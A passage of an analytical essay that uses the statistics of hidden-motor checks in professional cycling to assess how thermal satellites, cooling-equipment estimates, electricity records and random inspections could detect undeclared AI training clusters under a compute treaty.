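A long clean run becomes less likely as ps rises. Analysts conventionally reject any value of ps that would give the observed run less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for ps gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. For the 997 clean tests at the 2023 Tour, the limit is about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For the 160 X-rays alone, it is about 1.9 per cent.

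These are limits on p multiplied by s. To get a limit on p, the share of bicycles with motors, the analyst has to divide by s, and the answer depends heavily on what s is:

| Sensitivity | Limit on p from 997 tests | Limit on p from 160 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.3%, or less than one bicycle in a field of 176 | 1.9%, or about three |
| s = 0.1 | 3%, or about five | 19%, or about 33 |
| s = 0 | None | None |

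If the test were perfect, the 2023 figures would mean that few motors could have gone undetected. If it found only one motor in ten, five riders could have had motors without any being found. If it found none, every bicycle in the race could have had one, and more tests would not help, because the chance of missing every motor in n tests is (1 − 0)^n, which equals 1 for any n.

The total of 997 also combines two tests with different sensitivities. For a motor in the seat tube, both the tablet and the X-ray might be close to s = 1, and the limit of 0.3 per cent is about right. For the wheel in the Fraunhofer trial, the tablet's sensitivity was apparently zero, so only the X-rays count towards the limit, not the 837 magnetic scans. If an X-ray finds such a wheel 95 per cent of the time (an invented but plausible figure), the limit is about 2 per cent, or three or four riders.

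If 2 per cent of bicycles had motors and the tests found nine in ten of them, the chance of 997 clean results would be about one in 70 million. So motors can be common in the professional field only if the tests usually miss them or the cheats avoid the tests.

The formula applies equally to data centres. Inspectors who visited 160 of them and found no undeclared chips would get the same limit of 1.9 per cent, and would also have to divide it by the sensitivity of their inspections, which they might not know.

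### Repeated scans and untested races

The formula assumes that each test is independent and that officials choose bicycles at random from all those that might hide a motor. Neither assumption holds. With 176 starters, 997 checks is more than five per rider, so officials must have checked many bicycles more than once. The X-rays are concentrated too, since the race leader's bicycle is X-rayed after nearly every stage and only three riders wore the leader's yellow jersey in 2023.

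Repeating a scan helps if the first one missed a motor by chance. A test that works half the time, with independent errors, would find a motor at least once in five scans 97 per cent of the time. If the tablet cannot detect the device at all, the fifth scan will fail for the same reason as the first. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of failure to expect should count different bicycles instead of scans. If the 997 checks covered only 176 different bicycles, the limit on ps rises from 0.3 to 1.7 per cent. The true number of different bicycles lies between 176 and 997, because riders have more than one, but the UCI has not said how many it examined.

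A cheat who avoids the tests weakens the argument more, because p is the share of tested bicycles that have motors. The UCI says it checks bicycles at every event in the WorldTour, the top level of road racing. In 2023 the podcast RadioCycling asked 51 men's and women's races at that level for their figures. Only 24 supplied any, 12 said the UCI had not given them statistics, and 15 did not reply. The podcast found that officials made no checks on four of the 21 stages of that year's Giro d'Italia, including the opening time trial, and used no X-rays in the race, according to Canadian Cycling Magazine's *Bombshell report exposes UCI’s significant failures in regulating motor doping* (2023). Three stages of Paris–Nice had no checks, and the last stage of the Tour had no X-rays.

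The UCI replied that it had carried out 4,280 checks so far in 2023, 3,777 of them with the tablet, and that all were negative. The formula gives a limit on ps of 0.07 per cent for 4,280 clean checks. But these checks could not detect a rider who used a motor only on days without checks, and the gaps that RadioCycling found were large enough for a well-informed team to exploit.

Advance warning would have the same effect. In June 2016 Stade 2 reported that the UCI's technical director had alerted an electric-bicycle manufacturer to a police inquiry into hidden motors at the 2015 Tour. The UCI said it had full confidence in its staff, and the director kept his job.

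### Deterred cheats or missed motors

UCI officials take the clean record as a sign that the checks keep motors out. Amina Lanaya, the UCI's director general, said before the 2024 Tour that it was "impossible to slip through the net", according to the UCI. No number of clean tests could establish that, but it is reasonable to claim that imperfect checks can deter cheating if the likely penalty outweighs the likely gain.

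The timing of the one discovery fits this view. According to the Durango Herald, officials found Van den Driessche's motor at the first event where they used the magnetic scans, before cheats had much reason to expect them. The UCI scanned more than 10,000 bicycles in the first seven months of 2016 and reported no other case. A French criminal inquiry into hidden motors ended in 2020 without charges.

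How strongly the checks deter a rider depends on which motor the rider uses and for how many stages. In the illustrative figures, an ordinary rider with a motor in the frame has about a 13 per cent chance of being caught on one stage and, if each day's checks are independent, about a 95 per cent chance over 21 stages. If the tablet cannot detect the rider's wheel, only the random X-ray draw can catch the rider, and the chance is about 2 per cent on one stage and 35 per cent over the whole race. The checks should therefore do little to discourage a team-mate who uses such a wheel for a single stage.

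Clean checks could also mean that motors are present and the tests miss them. The tablet failed on the induction wheel, inspectors seldom opened a frame, and some stages had no checks. Lappartient himself said in 2017, "I worry that motors have been used", according to road.cc. A motor could therefore have escaped detection, but none of this is evidence that one did. Motors may also have been rare from the start, regardless of what the UCI did.

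More clean results will not show whether inspections are deterring cheats or missing motors, because both produce clean results. Agreement between tools is little help either. In 2016 the UCI said that thermal images and X-rays had confirmed the tablet's results at the Tour, but all of those results were negative. Two tests would both find nothing if the bicycles were clean, but also if neither test could detect a hidden motor.

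A blind trial would be more informative. Someone outside the inspection team would add bicycles with motors to those being scanned, without telling the inspectors which or how many. If the inspectors found all 20 of 20 motors, the sensitivity would be above 86 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by the same arithmetic as before. The organisers would need a separate trial for each kind of motor, since inspectors who find every motor in a seat tube might still miss motors in wheels. Microbac's trial is a step in this direction, but the UCI does not appear to have published a blind trial at a real race.

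### Informants, rewards and risk profiles

Since 2024 the UCI has put more effort into deciding which bicycles to examine. The UCI says its new strategy has four principles: "diversion, deterrence, detection and disruption". Nick Raudenski, a former investigator who runs the strategy, recruits confidential sources and draws up risk profiles to guide the checks. He told Reuters that he tries to think like a cheat and asks, "How would I do this and how would I get away with it?" (Daily Maverick, *Cycling’s war on hidden motors at Tour de France goes undercover*, 2025). He also called the contest an arms race, in which lighter and smaller components are harder to detect.

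In September 2024 the UCI's Management Committee approved a rewards programme. Reuters' *UCI to rely on informants in fight against tech cheats* described it as an offer of money for information about riders who use motors or other hidden propulsion. Informants can report in confidence through SpeakUp, an online platform the UCI has run since 2021.

Using information to choose which bicycles to check could work better than adding random checks. A check finds a motor with probability ps, where p is the chance that the bicycle has a motor and s is the chance that the scanner detects it. A better scanner can raise s only as far as 1, and X-rays may already be close to that. Information raises p, which starts much lower. If 0.3 per cent of bicycles had motors and X-rays found 95 per cent of them, officials would need about 350 random X-rays per motor found, nearly two Tours' worth at the 2024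 rate. If they X-rayed only bicycles named in tips, and one tip in ten were true, they would need about 11.

Informants can also reveal cases that the scanners miss. A rider can keep a motorised bicycle away from tested races, but anyone who builds the motor, fits it or charges the battery might still talk. Paid tips may be mistaken or malicious, but this matters less when an X-ray can quickly show whether a bicycle contains a motor. A tip about a past race is harder to use, because the motor may be gone by the time the UCI receives the tip.

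The programme does not appear to have led to a known case in professional racing so far. The UCI has not published how many tips it receives or how many checks they prompt, so outsiders cannot yet compare the results of those checks with the results of checks chosen by random draw.

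## What thermal cameras show on bicycles and data centres

Magnetic scans and X-rays can detect the parts of a motor whether or not it is running. A thermal camera can detect the heat of a running motor, so inspectors can use it from the roadside during a race. It is also the only bicycle check that someone could use on a data centre from outside the fence or from orbit.

### Seven warm bicycles in Italy

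In March 2016 Thierry Vildary of Stade 2 and Marco Bonarrigo of Corriere della Sera took a thermal camera to two professional races in Italy, the one-day Strade Bianche and the Coppi e Bartali stage race. They disguised it as an ordinary video camera, according to Cycling Weekly's *Riders used motors in Strade Bianche and Coppi e Bartali, alleges report*, and reported seven bicycles with heat from suspected motors. The heat came from the seat tube in five of them and from the rear hub and cassette (the sprockets beside the hub) in the other two. Bend Bulletin's *Signs of motorized bicycles found in pro peloton* (2016) adds that they placed the camera along the Strade Bianche route and also filmed a gran fondo, a race open to amateurs, where at least one bicycle was suspiciously warm around the cranks.

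In one thermal image from Strade Bianche, a rear hub glowed almost as brightly as the riders' legs. Cyclingnews reported that independent engineers had ruled out electronic gears and other legal electronics as the heat source. But the journalists had no motor to show, and the UCI made no inspection at Strade Bianche that could have found one. The original reports named no riders. In June Stade 2 linked one image to a rider, according to road.cc, but none of the images appears to have led to a sanction. Cyclingnews' *53-year-old amateur rider caught using hidden motor at Italian race* noted in 2017 that no top-level rider had yet been found guilty.

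The picture of a motor glowing inside a frame that road.cc published with the story came from a demonstration, not a race. The operator of a thermal camera chooses which temperatures the colours represent, so a part a few degrees warmer than its surroundings can look as hot as a much warmer one. An anonymous reader commented below the article that the colours covered a range of more than 20°C in the demonstration pictures but seemed to cover less than 10°C in the race pictures. If the reader was right, the race pictures exaggerated the heat.

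### What the camera measures

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. The power from each square metre is εσT⁴, where T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant, and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 for how well the material radiates. A thermal camera measures part of this radiation and calculates a temperature from an assumed emissivity. This estimate works well for painted carbon, which has an emissivity of about 0.9. Polished metal radiates poorly and reflects a lot, so a shiny hub can look warm when it reflects the rider's legs or a sunlit road.

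The camera also sees only the outside of the frame, so a motor's heat has to reach the surface first. A motor that delivers 100 watts at 80 per cent efficiency draws 125 watts from its battery and sheds the other 25 as heat. Suppose it is as long as a Vivax motor, about 22 cm, and sits in a tube 3.5 cm wide. The heat then leaves through about 0.024 square metres of frame, and the surface warms by

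ΔT = P / (hA)

where P is the heat in watts, A is the area, and h measures how well the passing air carries heat away. At 36 km/h, h is roughly 70 watts per square metre per degree, so the tube would end up about 15°C warmer than the air. A thermal camera would easily pick that up. But the tube takes several minutes to get that warm. If the motor and the tube around it weigh 0.7 kg, a 30-second burst would warm the surface by only about 2°C.

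At the same efficiency, one of Varjas's 25-watt hub motors would give off only about 6 watts of heat. A legal bicycle produces about as much in nearly the same place. A chain drive typically loses 2 to 4 per cent of the rider's power, or 5 to 10 watts at 250 watts, and some of that heat appears at the cassette. The tyres turn about another 40 watts into heat on a smooth road, and more on gravel. The two warm hubs are therefore weak evidence of motors.

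The five warm seat tubes are harder to explain. The only bearings in a seat tube are at the bottom, around the pedal axle, and they lose very little power as heat. Sunlight can warm a dark frame by several degrees, but it should warm the other bicycles in the race too. An analyst would need the actual temperatures to judge the images, as well as readings from other bicycles that passed the same spot at the same time.

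Thermal cameras measure the temperature of small parts less accurately from farther away. A pixel that covers an angle of a thousandth of a radian spans 1 cm of the scene at 10 metres and 5 cm at 50 metres. At 50 metres the seat tube no longer fills a pixel, so the camera averages the tube's temperature with that of whatever is behind it, which may be the rider's leg.

### The UCI's objections

The UCI had tried thermal imaging before the broadcast because it expected this to be the most useful method. Road.cc reported that the UCI found it "much less effective" than magnetic scanning. The UCI's main objection was that a thermal camera can detect a motor only while the motor is running or still warm. The only motor the UCI had ever found, Van den Driessche's, was off when officials checked the bicycle, so a thermal camera would have missed it.

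The UCI also pointed out that bearings, tyres and the rider's body give off heat, and said the pictures in the broadcast were consistent with normal heat from moving parts. The camera needs a clear view of a moving bicycle, and a cheap screen can hide the heat. Brian Cookson, the UCI's president at the time, admitted that thermal cameras can detect hidden motors, according to Cyclingnews' *UCI reveals technology used to detect mechanical doping*. But he called the programme's results inconclusive and worried about the safety of filming riders from motorbikes alongside them.

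The objection about cold motors is decisive before a race but weaker at the finish. In still air, the motor in the worked example would take about 20 minutes to lose two-thirds of its extra warmth, so a prompt check could catch a rider who had used it in the final sprint. On a moving bicycle it would cool that much in about three minutes, so a motor last used half an hour before the finish would have no detectable warmth left.

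The UCI's claim about screens is also plausible, because a screen can delay heat from escaping, though it cannot get rid of it. In ten minutes the motor would give off 15,000 joules, which about 75 grams of melting wax could absorb. The UCI's explanation for the pictures is less convincing, since friction accounts for a warm hub better than for a warm seat tube. The UCI also had an interest in defending the scanner it had just bought.

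Not everyone in the sport accepted its answer. Cycling Weekly's *MPCC calls on UCI to open investigation into motorised bikes* reported that the Movement for Credible Cycling, an association of teams, wanted thermal cameras at races. SBS's *Tour mechanical doping tests all negative* (2016) reported that the UCI used them at that summer's Tour de France. Cyclingnews reported that a motorbike occasionally followed the race in 2016 and 2017 with a thermal camera, which detected nothing.

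In March 2018 the UCI (2018) listed thermal cameras among the tools it was already using, and it used them again during stages of that year's Tour. It reported how many magnetic scans and X-rays it did at the race but not how many thermal checks, so nobody can work out how many motors the clean thermal results rule out. The UCI's plan for the 2025 Tour did not mention thermal cameras.

### The Andreoli case

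A thermal camera did play a part in one case. On 29 July 2017 Alessandro Andreoli, a 53-year-old amateur, finished third in a race at Bedizzole, near Brescia in northern Italy. Emiliano Scalfi, an official of the sports body overseeing the race, said the organisers already had "precise information". They pointed a thermal camera at the riders, and Scalfi said one seat tube looked as if it had a fire inside.

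After the finish, the organisers asked Andreoli to go with two commissaires to an authorised centre to have the bicycle checked. According to Scalfi, he then admitted that it contained a motor. But Andreoli told La Gazzetta dello Sport that he had admitted nothing, had left because he was late for a wedding, and had bought the bicycle from a stranger in Tuscany (summarised in Blazkova, 2017, *Thermal Camera Disqualifies Italian Cyclist for Mechanical Doping*). Argon 18, the manufacturer named on the frame, found that it was a counterfeit.

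The organisers received a tip first, and the camera then gave them a reason to stop a particular rider. Scalfi says Andreoli confessed before anyone opened the bicycle, so the public evidence is a thermal image and a confession that Andreoli denies making. The image is still better evidence than the Italian pictures of 2016, because the organisers already had a reason to suspect the rider. It also came from the type of motor that thermal cameras detect most easily, a large one in the seat tube.

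### Why a data centre cannot hide its heat in wax

A bicycle motor turns most of its electricity into motion, but a data centre turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, because computer chips do no mechanical work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the heat from 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt each. At the worldwide average of about 670 watts per H100-equivalent, the total would be nearer 7 megawatts. Ten megawatts is 400,000 times the heat from the motor in the worked example.

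A rider who uses a motor for ten minutes can store the heat and release it later. A training run lasts for weeks or months, and 10 megawatts of heat would melt about 2,600 tonnes of ice in a day, so the operator has to remove the heat as fast as the chips produce it. This usually takes large machines outside the building. The heat could go into water instead, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that a data centre on the seabed would leave much less trace at the surface than the warm discharge from a coastal power station.

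### Thermal images from orbit

SatVu, a British company, sells satellite images in which each pixel covers 3.5 metres of ground. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023, according to the European Space Agency, and failed that December. HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported the first images from a third satellite in December.

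SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining company's large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and SatVu used it to tell which parts of the site were active. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* concluded that HotSat-1 had probably taken the image in 2023, two years before its release, although SatVu promoted it as showing near-real-time activity. The site is probably the Riot Platforms mine, which uses 700 megawatts. It would then give off about 70 times as much heat as 10,000 H100-equivalents, which makes it easy to detect.

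HotSat-2 has since produced more timely results. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes an image of the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba, taken on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first fuel from domestic crude. The image demonstrates that a satellite can show activity before anyone announces it. SatVu also concluded from a night image that the Gorgon gas plant in Australia was running at half capacity, but this figure is harder to assess because SatVu sells the images and gave no margin of error.

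Each thermal pixel covers about 12 square metres, which is enough to show that a row of chillers is warm but not to count their fans. HotSat-2's camera also works at wavelengths where sunlight reflects off roofs and metal, so night images are easier to interpret. How warm the equipment looks also depends on the type of cooling. An evaporative cooling tower carries away most of its heat as water vapour, so its surfaces can stay fairly cool while it sheds many megawatts. An air-cooled chiller that removes the same amount of heat blows out hot, dry air and should look much warmer.

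A rider can defeat a thermal camera by switching the motor off before the check, and the operator of a hidden cluster could similarly pause work when a thermal satellite passes. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite: HOTSAT-2* lists an orbit that crosses the equator at noon local time, and therefore also around midnight on the other side of the Earth, so the operator would know when to expect a pass. Pausing for an hour around noon and another around midnight would take up about 8 per cent of the cluster's running time. SatVu plans seven satellites, and if they pass at different hours, the operator would lose far more running time by pausing for each of them.

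### Estimating a site's size from its fans

Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres mainly from ordinary satellite photographs, in which each pixel can cover 30 cm or less. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

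The cooling equipment provides the estimate. An analyst identifies its type, counts the units and their fans, and measures the size of the fans. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found formulas that relate these features to the heat each unit can remove. The analyst then calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a data centre contains, it infers the likely type from the owner and the date. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment need.

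At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water capacity, as stated in a permit for the building, works out to about 212 megawatts.

Few estimates will be that accurate. The product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of it, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those figures, so the agreement is not an independent test. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for xAI's Colossus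 site using Epoch AI's method, compared with a published figure of 300.

Errors of this size hardly affect a judgement about whether a site is among the world's largest, but they matter a great deal to an inspector checking a declaration. If an estimate of 100,000 H100-equivalents can be off by up to a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be anywhere from about 71,000 to 140,000, and the estimate could not reveal 5,000 undeclared chips. Cooling equipment also indicates only how much computing a site could support, so Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to find out when a site has started operating.

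Misidentifying the equipment can lead to much larger errors. When Epoch AI treated the machines at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The machines turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

The method does not work at all on some buildings. A standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. A company trying to evade inspectors could copy the design, though Amazon did not intend it for that purpose. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as operators fit more power into each building.

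### The size at which detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the appearance of data centres changes with size. At about 10,000 H100-equivalents, they consider satellite detection reliable if nobody has tried to hide the site. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A row of towers beside a small building is suspicious because, in the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

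| H100-equivalents | Heat | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on very large buildings |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A few outdoor condensers | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings |

A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents has ordinary-looking equipment, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. A thermal satellite might show that a single chiller was warm, but this would not distinguish the data centre from a supermarket, whose chiller would also be warm.

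The practical evidence comes from Joshua Clymer's data centre classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten use to test satellite detection. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). By the arithmetic used for clean bicycle checks, four misses in a row are compatible with a sensitivity of up to 53 per cent for sites that small. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure depends on this one analysis, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's methods might reveal smaller sites.

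If the 10-megawatt limit is about right, it is too high for some possible agreements. A cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents, which just qualifies as large-scale in Baker and colleagues' terms, gives off between 3 and 4 megawatts of heat. That is about the size of the largest site the classifier missed. A 10-megawatt site could already run about 15,000 H100-equivalents at 670 watts each. Because the satellite detects cooling equipment, a site of that size will be able to do more computing as chips become more efficient, without becoming easier to detect.

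Aircraft and drones can take side-on pictures with centimetre detail, which helps analysts identify equipment. Photographs from a specially commissioned flight over Colossus in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines when xAI had permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But that was a known site in open airspace. At a small site, sharper pictures would still show the same unremarkable chillers. A state can also bar foreign aircraft from its airspace, whereas satellites need no permission to pass overhead.

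All these sizes are for sites that the owner has not tried to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

### Running, computing or training

Heat in a bicycle's seat tube is suspicious because nothing legal there should produce much of it. Industrial buildings normally give off heat, so an inspector who detects it still has to establish whether it comes from computers and, if so, whether those computers are training an AI model.

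Heat in a thermal image is good evidence that something is running. SatVu's pictures of the Cuban refinery and the Texas mine showed activity that an ordinary photograph might have missed. The absence of heat is weaker evidence that a site is idle, since the operator may have paused work while the satellite passed over or sent the heat into water.

An analyst has to combine thermal images with other evidence, such as the generators and substation that Epoch AI looks for, to decide whether the heat comes from computing. Repeated images can help, because the chillers on an office building work less at night and in winter, while a training cluster produces much the same heat around the clock. But refrigerated warehouses and many factories also run day and night. Electricity records have a similar weakness, since they show a steady load but not what it is for.

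A thermal image cannot show that computers are training an AI model. The Texas site has the chillers, transformers and electrical yards of a large data centre, but its owner mines bitcoin. Even at a site full of AI chips, the cooling equipment looks the same whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. An inspector would need access to the site or its records to tell the difference.

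Measuring heat can still put an upper limit on how much computing a site is doing. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a site that sheds 1 megawatt cannot be running more than about 1,400 of them at full power. If inspectors could measure all the heat leaving a site, including heat carried away by water, they could reject a claim that a much larger cluster was running there, or confirm that a supposedly idle one was drawing little power.

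## Finding a data centre that nobody declared

Officials at the Tour de France know where and when the bicycles will appear, but an inspector looking for an undeclared data centre does not know where to look. The inspector therefore first needs a list of suspect sites, and even perfect inspections of those sites will miss the data centre if it is not on the list.

Satellite images can reveal the larger sites, down to about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to hide them. To find smaller or hidden sites, the inspector has to rely on electricity records, documents that track chips and equipment, and people who know about the site.

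### What an electricity meter can show

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, worked out how small a cluster US electricity records could reveal. The paper calls each cluster an "island" because it considers training one model across many small clusters at separate sites. Each island trains its own full copy of the model for a while, then exchanges its changes with the others over a network. DiLoCo is the best-known method of this kind. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step, so developers put them all in one building.

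The smallest island in the paper has 16 H100s, and the largest for which it gives inspection figures has 2,048. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, would require owners to register clusters larger than about 16 H100s.

Parshall assumes that the island gets its power from the public grid and that the inspector can trust the meters. The results therefore suit a government searching its own territory for private violators. They would be of little use against a government that hides a cluster and also controls the electricity company.

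The paper's figure for power, 3.3 megawatts for 2,048 chips or 1.6 kilowatts each, is higher than the usual figure of about 1 kilowatt because it includes cooling. An H100 itself uses 700 watts, which leaves out the other processors, memory and fans in its server. Nvidia rates its standard eight-chip server at 10.2 kilowatts, and in practice jobs use about 80 per cent of that, or about 1 kilowatt per chip. Parshall adds 60 per cent for cooling, from a plausible range of 30 to 110 per cent. The worldwide average of about 670 watts per H100-equivalent is lower because it includes newer chips that do more work per watt. On Parshall's figures, a cluster of 5,000 actual H100s would draw about 8 megawatts, close to the size that satellites can detect, instead of 3 to 4.

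A 16-chip island would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American households, which rules out an ordinary home. But about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts.

The pattern of use is more revealing. A customer's load factor is its average load divided by its peak load. A typical business that closes at night has a load factor of about 0.5, while an island that trains around the clock has one close to 1. Parshall examined 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts and found only six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for the roughly 490,000 US buildings of that size, inspectors would have fewer than 4,000 to look into. This estimate is rough because the sample consists mostly of university and public buildings. An owner could make the load look more normal by running the chips half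 the time, but would then need twice as many chips.

Electricity companies already find hidden loads as small as that of a 16-chip island. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what such an island uses. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that they did this at about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, says its smart-meter programme cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

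These cases make the search look easier than it would be. Nearly all of them involved stolen power or a home account used for business, so the power company was losing money and had a reason to look. BC Hydro also compared the power leaving its substations with the total on its customers' meters. That method finds only power nobody has paid for, so it would miss a hidden cluster whose operator pays the bills.

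Parshall also tested whether an inspector could detect an island from the feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood. Parshall added the recorded power use of real training jobs, which rises and falls with each training step, to recordings from the California Institute of Technology campus. A detector found this pulse in nearly every hour when the island drew all its power from one of the line's three wires. When the island spread its load evenly over the three, the detector mostly lost the pulse upstream of the building's own meter.

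False alarms are a bigger obstacle. The detector's threshold allowed about one a day on each feeder, and the United States has about 200,000 feeders, so a national search would produce roughly six million false alarms a month. Parshall says an AI model wrote the appendices that report these tests, which is another reason for someone else to repeat them.

### A cluster behind someone else's meter

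An island is much harder to find if it shares a meter with a larger electricity user, such as a factory. Parshall assumes that somebody would notice an island that used more than a fifth of the power on the meter. The host site must therefore use at least five times as much as the island.

| Size of island | Power it draws | US sites large enough to host it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 26 kilowatts | About 235,000 |
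| 2,048 H100s | 3.3 megawatts | Fewer than 1,000 |
| About 20,000 H100s | 32 megawatts | About 50 |

The 50 largest sites are industrial plants such as refineries, steel mills, metal smelters and chip factories. About half generate their own power, so the electricity company's meter would miss some of a hidden data centre's consumption. But these plants have to account for the power they generate and sell, so 32 missing megawatts would still leave a gap in their figures.

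The one-fifth rule is an assumption about what a good search of the records would catch, so Parshall compared it with a very simple search. This search flagged any meter whose monthly use rose by at least 20 per cent and stayed up for six months. On real records with an artificial 16-chip island added, it missed 17 to 26 per cent of the islands considered detectable under the rule, after weighting for the national mix of customers. It also flagged 17 of 804 meters that had no island. A better search would probably miss fewer, but nobody has measured one. For now, electricity records can shorten the list of suspect sites, but the list may leave out some hidden clusters.

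### How many sites to visit

Suppose a country has 1,000 possible host sites, 10 of them hide chips, and the inspectors don't know which. They visit k different sites at random. If an inspection always finds the chips at a site that has them, the chance of missing all 10 sites is about (1 − k/1000)^10. This falls to 0.05 when k is about 260, so 260 inspections would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden cluster.

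More generally, the number of inspections is

k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / s

where N is the number of possible hosts, S is the number that hide chips, g is the desired chance of at least one find, and s is the sensitivity of a single inspection. This is the formula Parshall uses. If inspectors detect a hidden cluster only half the time they visit one, they need twice as many visits.

| Sites hiding chips, out of 1,000 | Sensitivity of one inspection | Inspections for a 95% chance of a find |
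|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | About 260 |
| 10 | 0.5 | About 520 |
| 1 | 1 | 950 |
| 1 | 0.5 | About 4,400, with repeat visits |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single hidden site, inspectors have to visit 95 per cent of the sites. At a sensitivity of 0.5, even visiting all 1,000 would give only a 50 per cent chance, so they would need 4,400 visits, going round the sites more than four times. The formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that no site needs a second visit. The figure of 4,400 also assumes that a second visit is as likely to succeed as the first, but a cluster hidden well enough to escape one team will probably escape the next, as with repeated scans of one bicycle.

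The UCI's rules let a team work out which of its riders is least likely to face an X-ray. Random selection avoids this problem, because a violator gains nothing by choosing one host over another if every host has the same chance of a visit. But the violator can still choose a site that is not on the list, such as one with its own power supply.

Finding one site is also a modest goal. In the first example, 260 visits would uncover two or three of the 10 sites on average, and the inspectors would need evidence from those to find the rest.

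### What this would take in the United States

Parshall applied the formula to the whole country. The violator has two years to finish a training run, because a longer run would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. The chips run at 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, which is about twice their peak 16-bit speed. The table shows how many sites the violator would need and how many random inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years.

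| Total operations in the run | 16-chip islands | 128-chip islands | 2,048-chip islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 sites, 24,000 inspections a year | 2 sites, 8,200 | 1 site, 330 |
| 10^26 | 131 sites, 2,600 | 18 sites, 1,600 | 1 site, 330 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 sites, 270 | 174 sites, 180 | 12 sites, 77 |

For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall concludes that the task is "tractable if not perfect".

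The inspection counts in the table rest on assumptions that favour the inspectors. One is that they know the size of the islands and can draw up the right list of hosts. If they had to allow for every size, they would need about 40,000 inspections a year for a run of 10^25 operations, 6,700 for 10^26 and 800 for 10^27. The others are that every inspection succeeds and that electricity records expose every island above the one-fifth limit. For a run of 10^26 operations on 16-chip islands, a sensitivity of 0.5 would double the count from 2,600 to 5,200 inspections, and adding back the sites that the simple search missed would nearly double it again, to about 10,000.

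A large national agency could still handle those numbers. An international inspectorate would find it harder, because it would be asking to enter thousands of businesses that had given no cause for suspicion.

The top row matters most for an agreement with a low limit. A run that only just counts as large-scale, 5,000 H100s for 90 days, takes about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. On Parshall's assumptions, about 310 chips could do the same work in two years. They would fill 20 islands of 16 chips, each far too small for a satellite to pick out. Finding one of these islands would take roughly 16,000 random inspections a year.

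The right target for detection depends on what the violator stands to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, in which a rational violator cheats only if

P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty)

If a secret model would be worth nine times the penalty, inspectors need a better than 90 per cent chance of catching the violator to deter a violation. A state that expects a decisive military advantage might accept worse odds. Raising the target chance of detection from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 1.4 times as many inspections, so a demanding target is practical if the list of hosts is sound.

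### Following the chips and the equipment

Sales records can produce a much shorter list than electricity meters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is also a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

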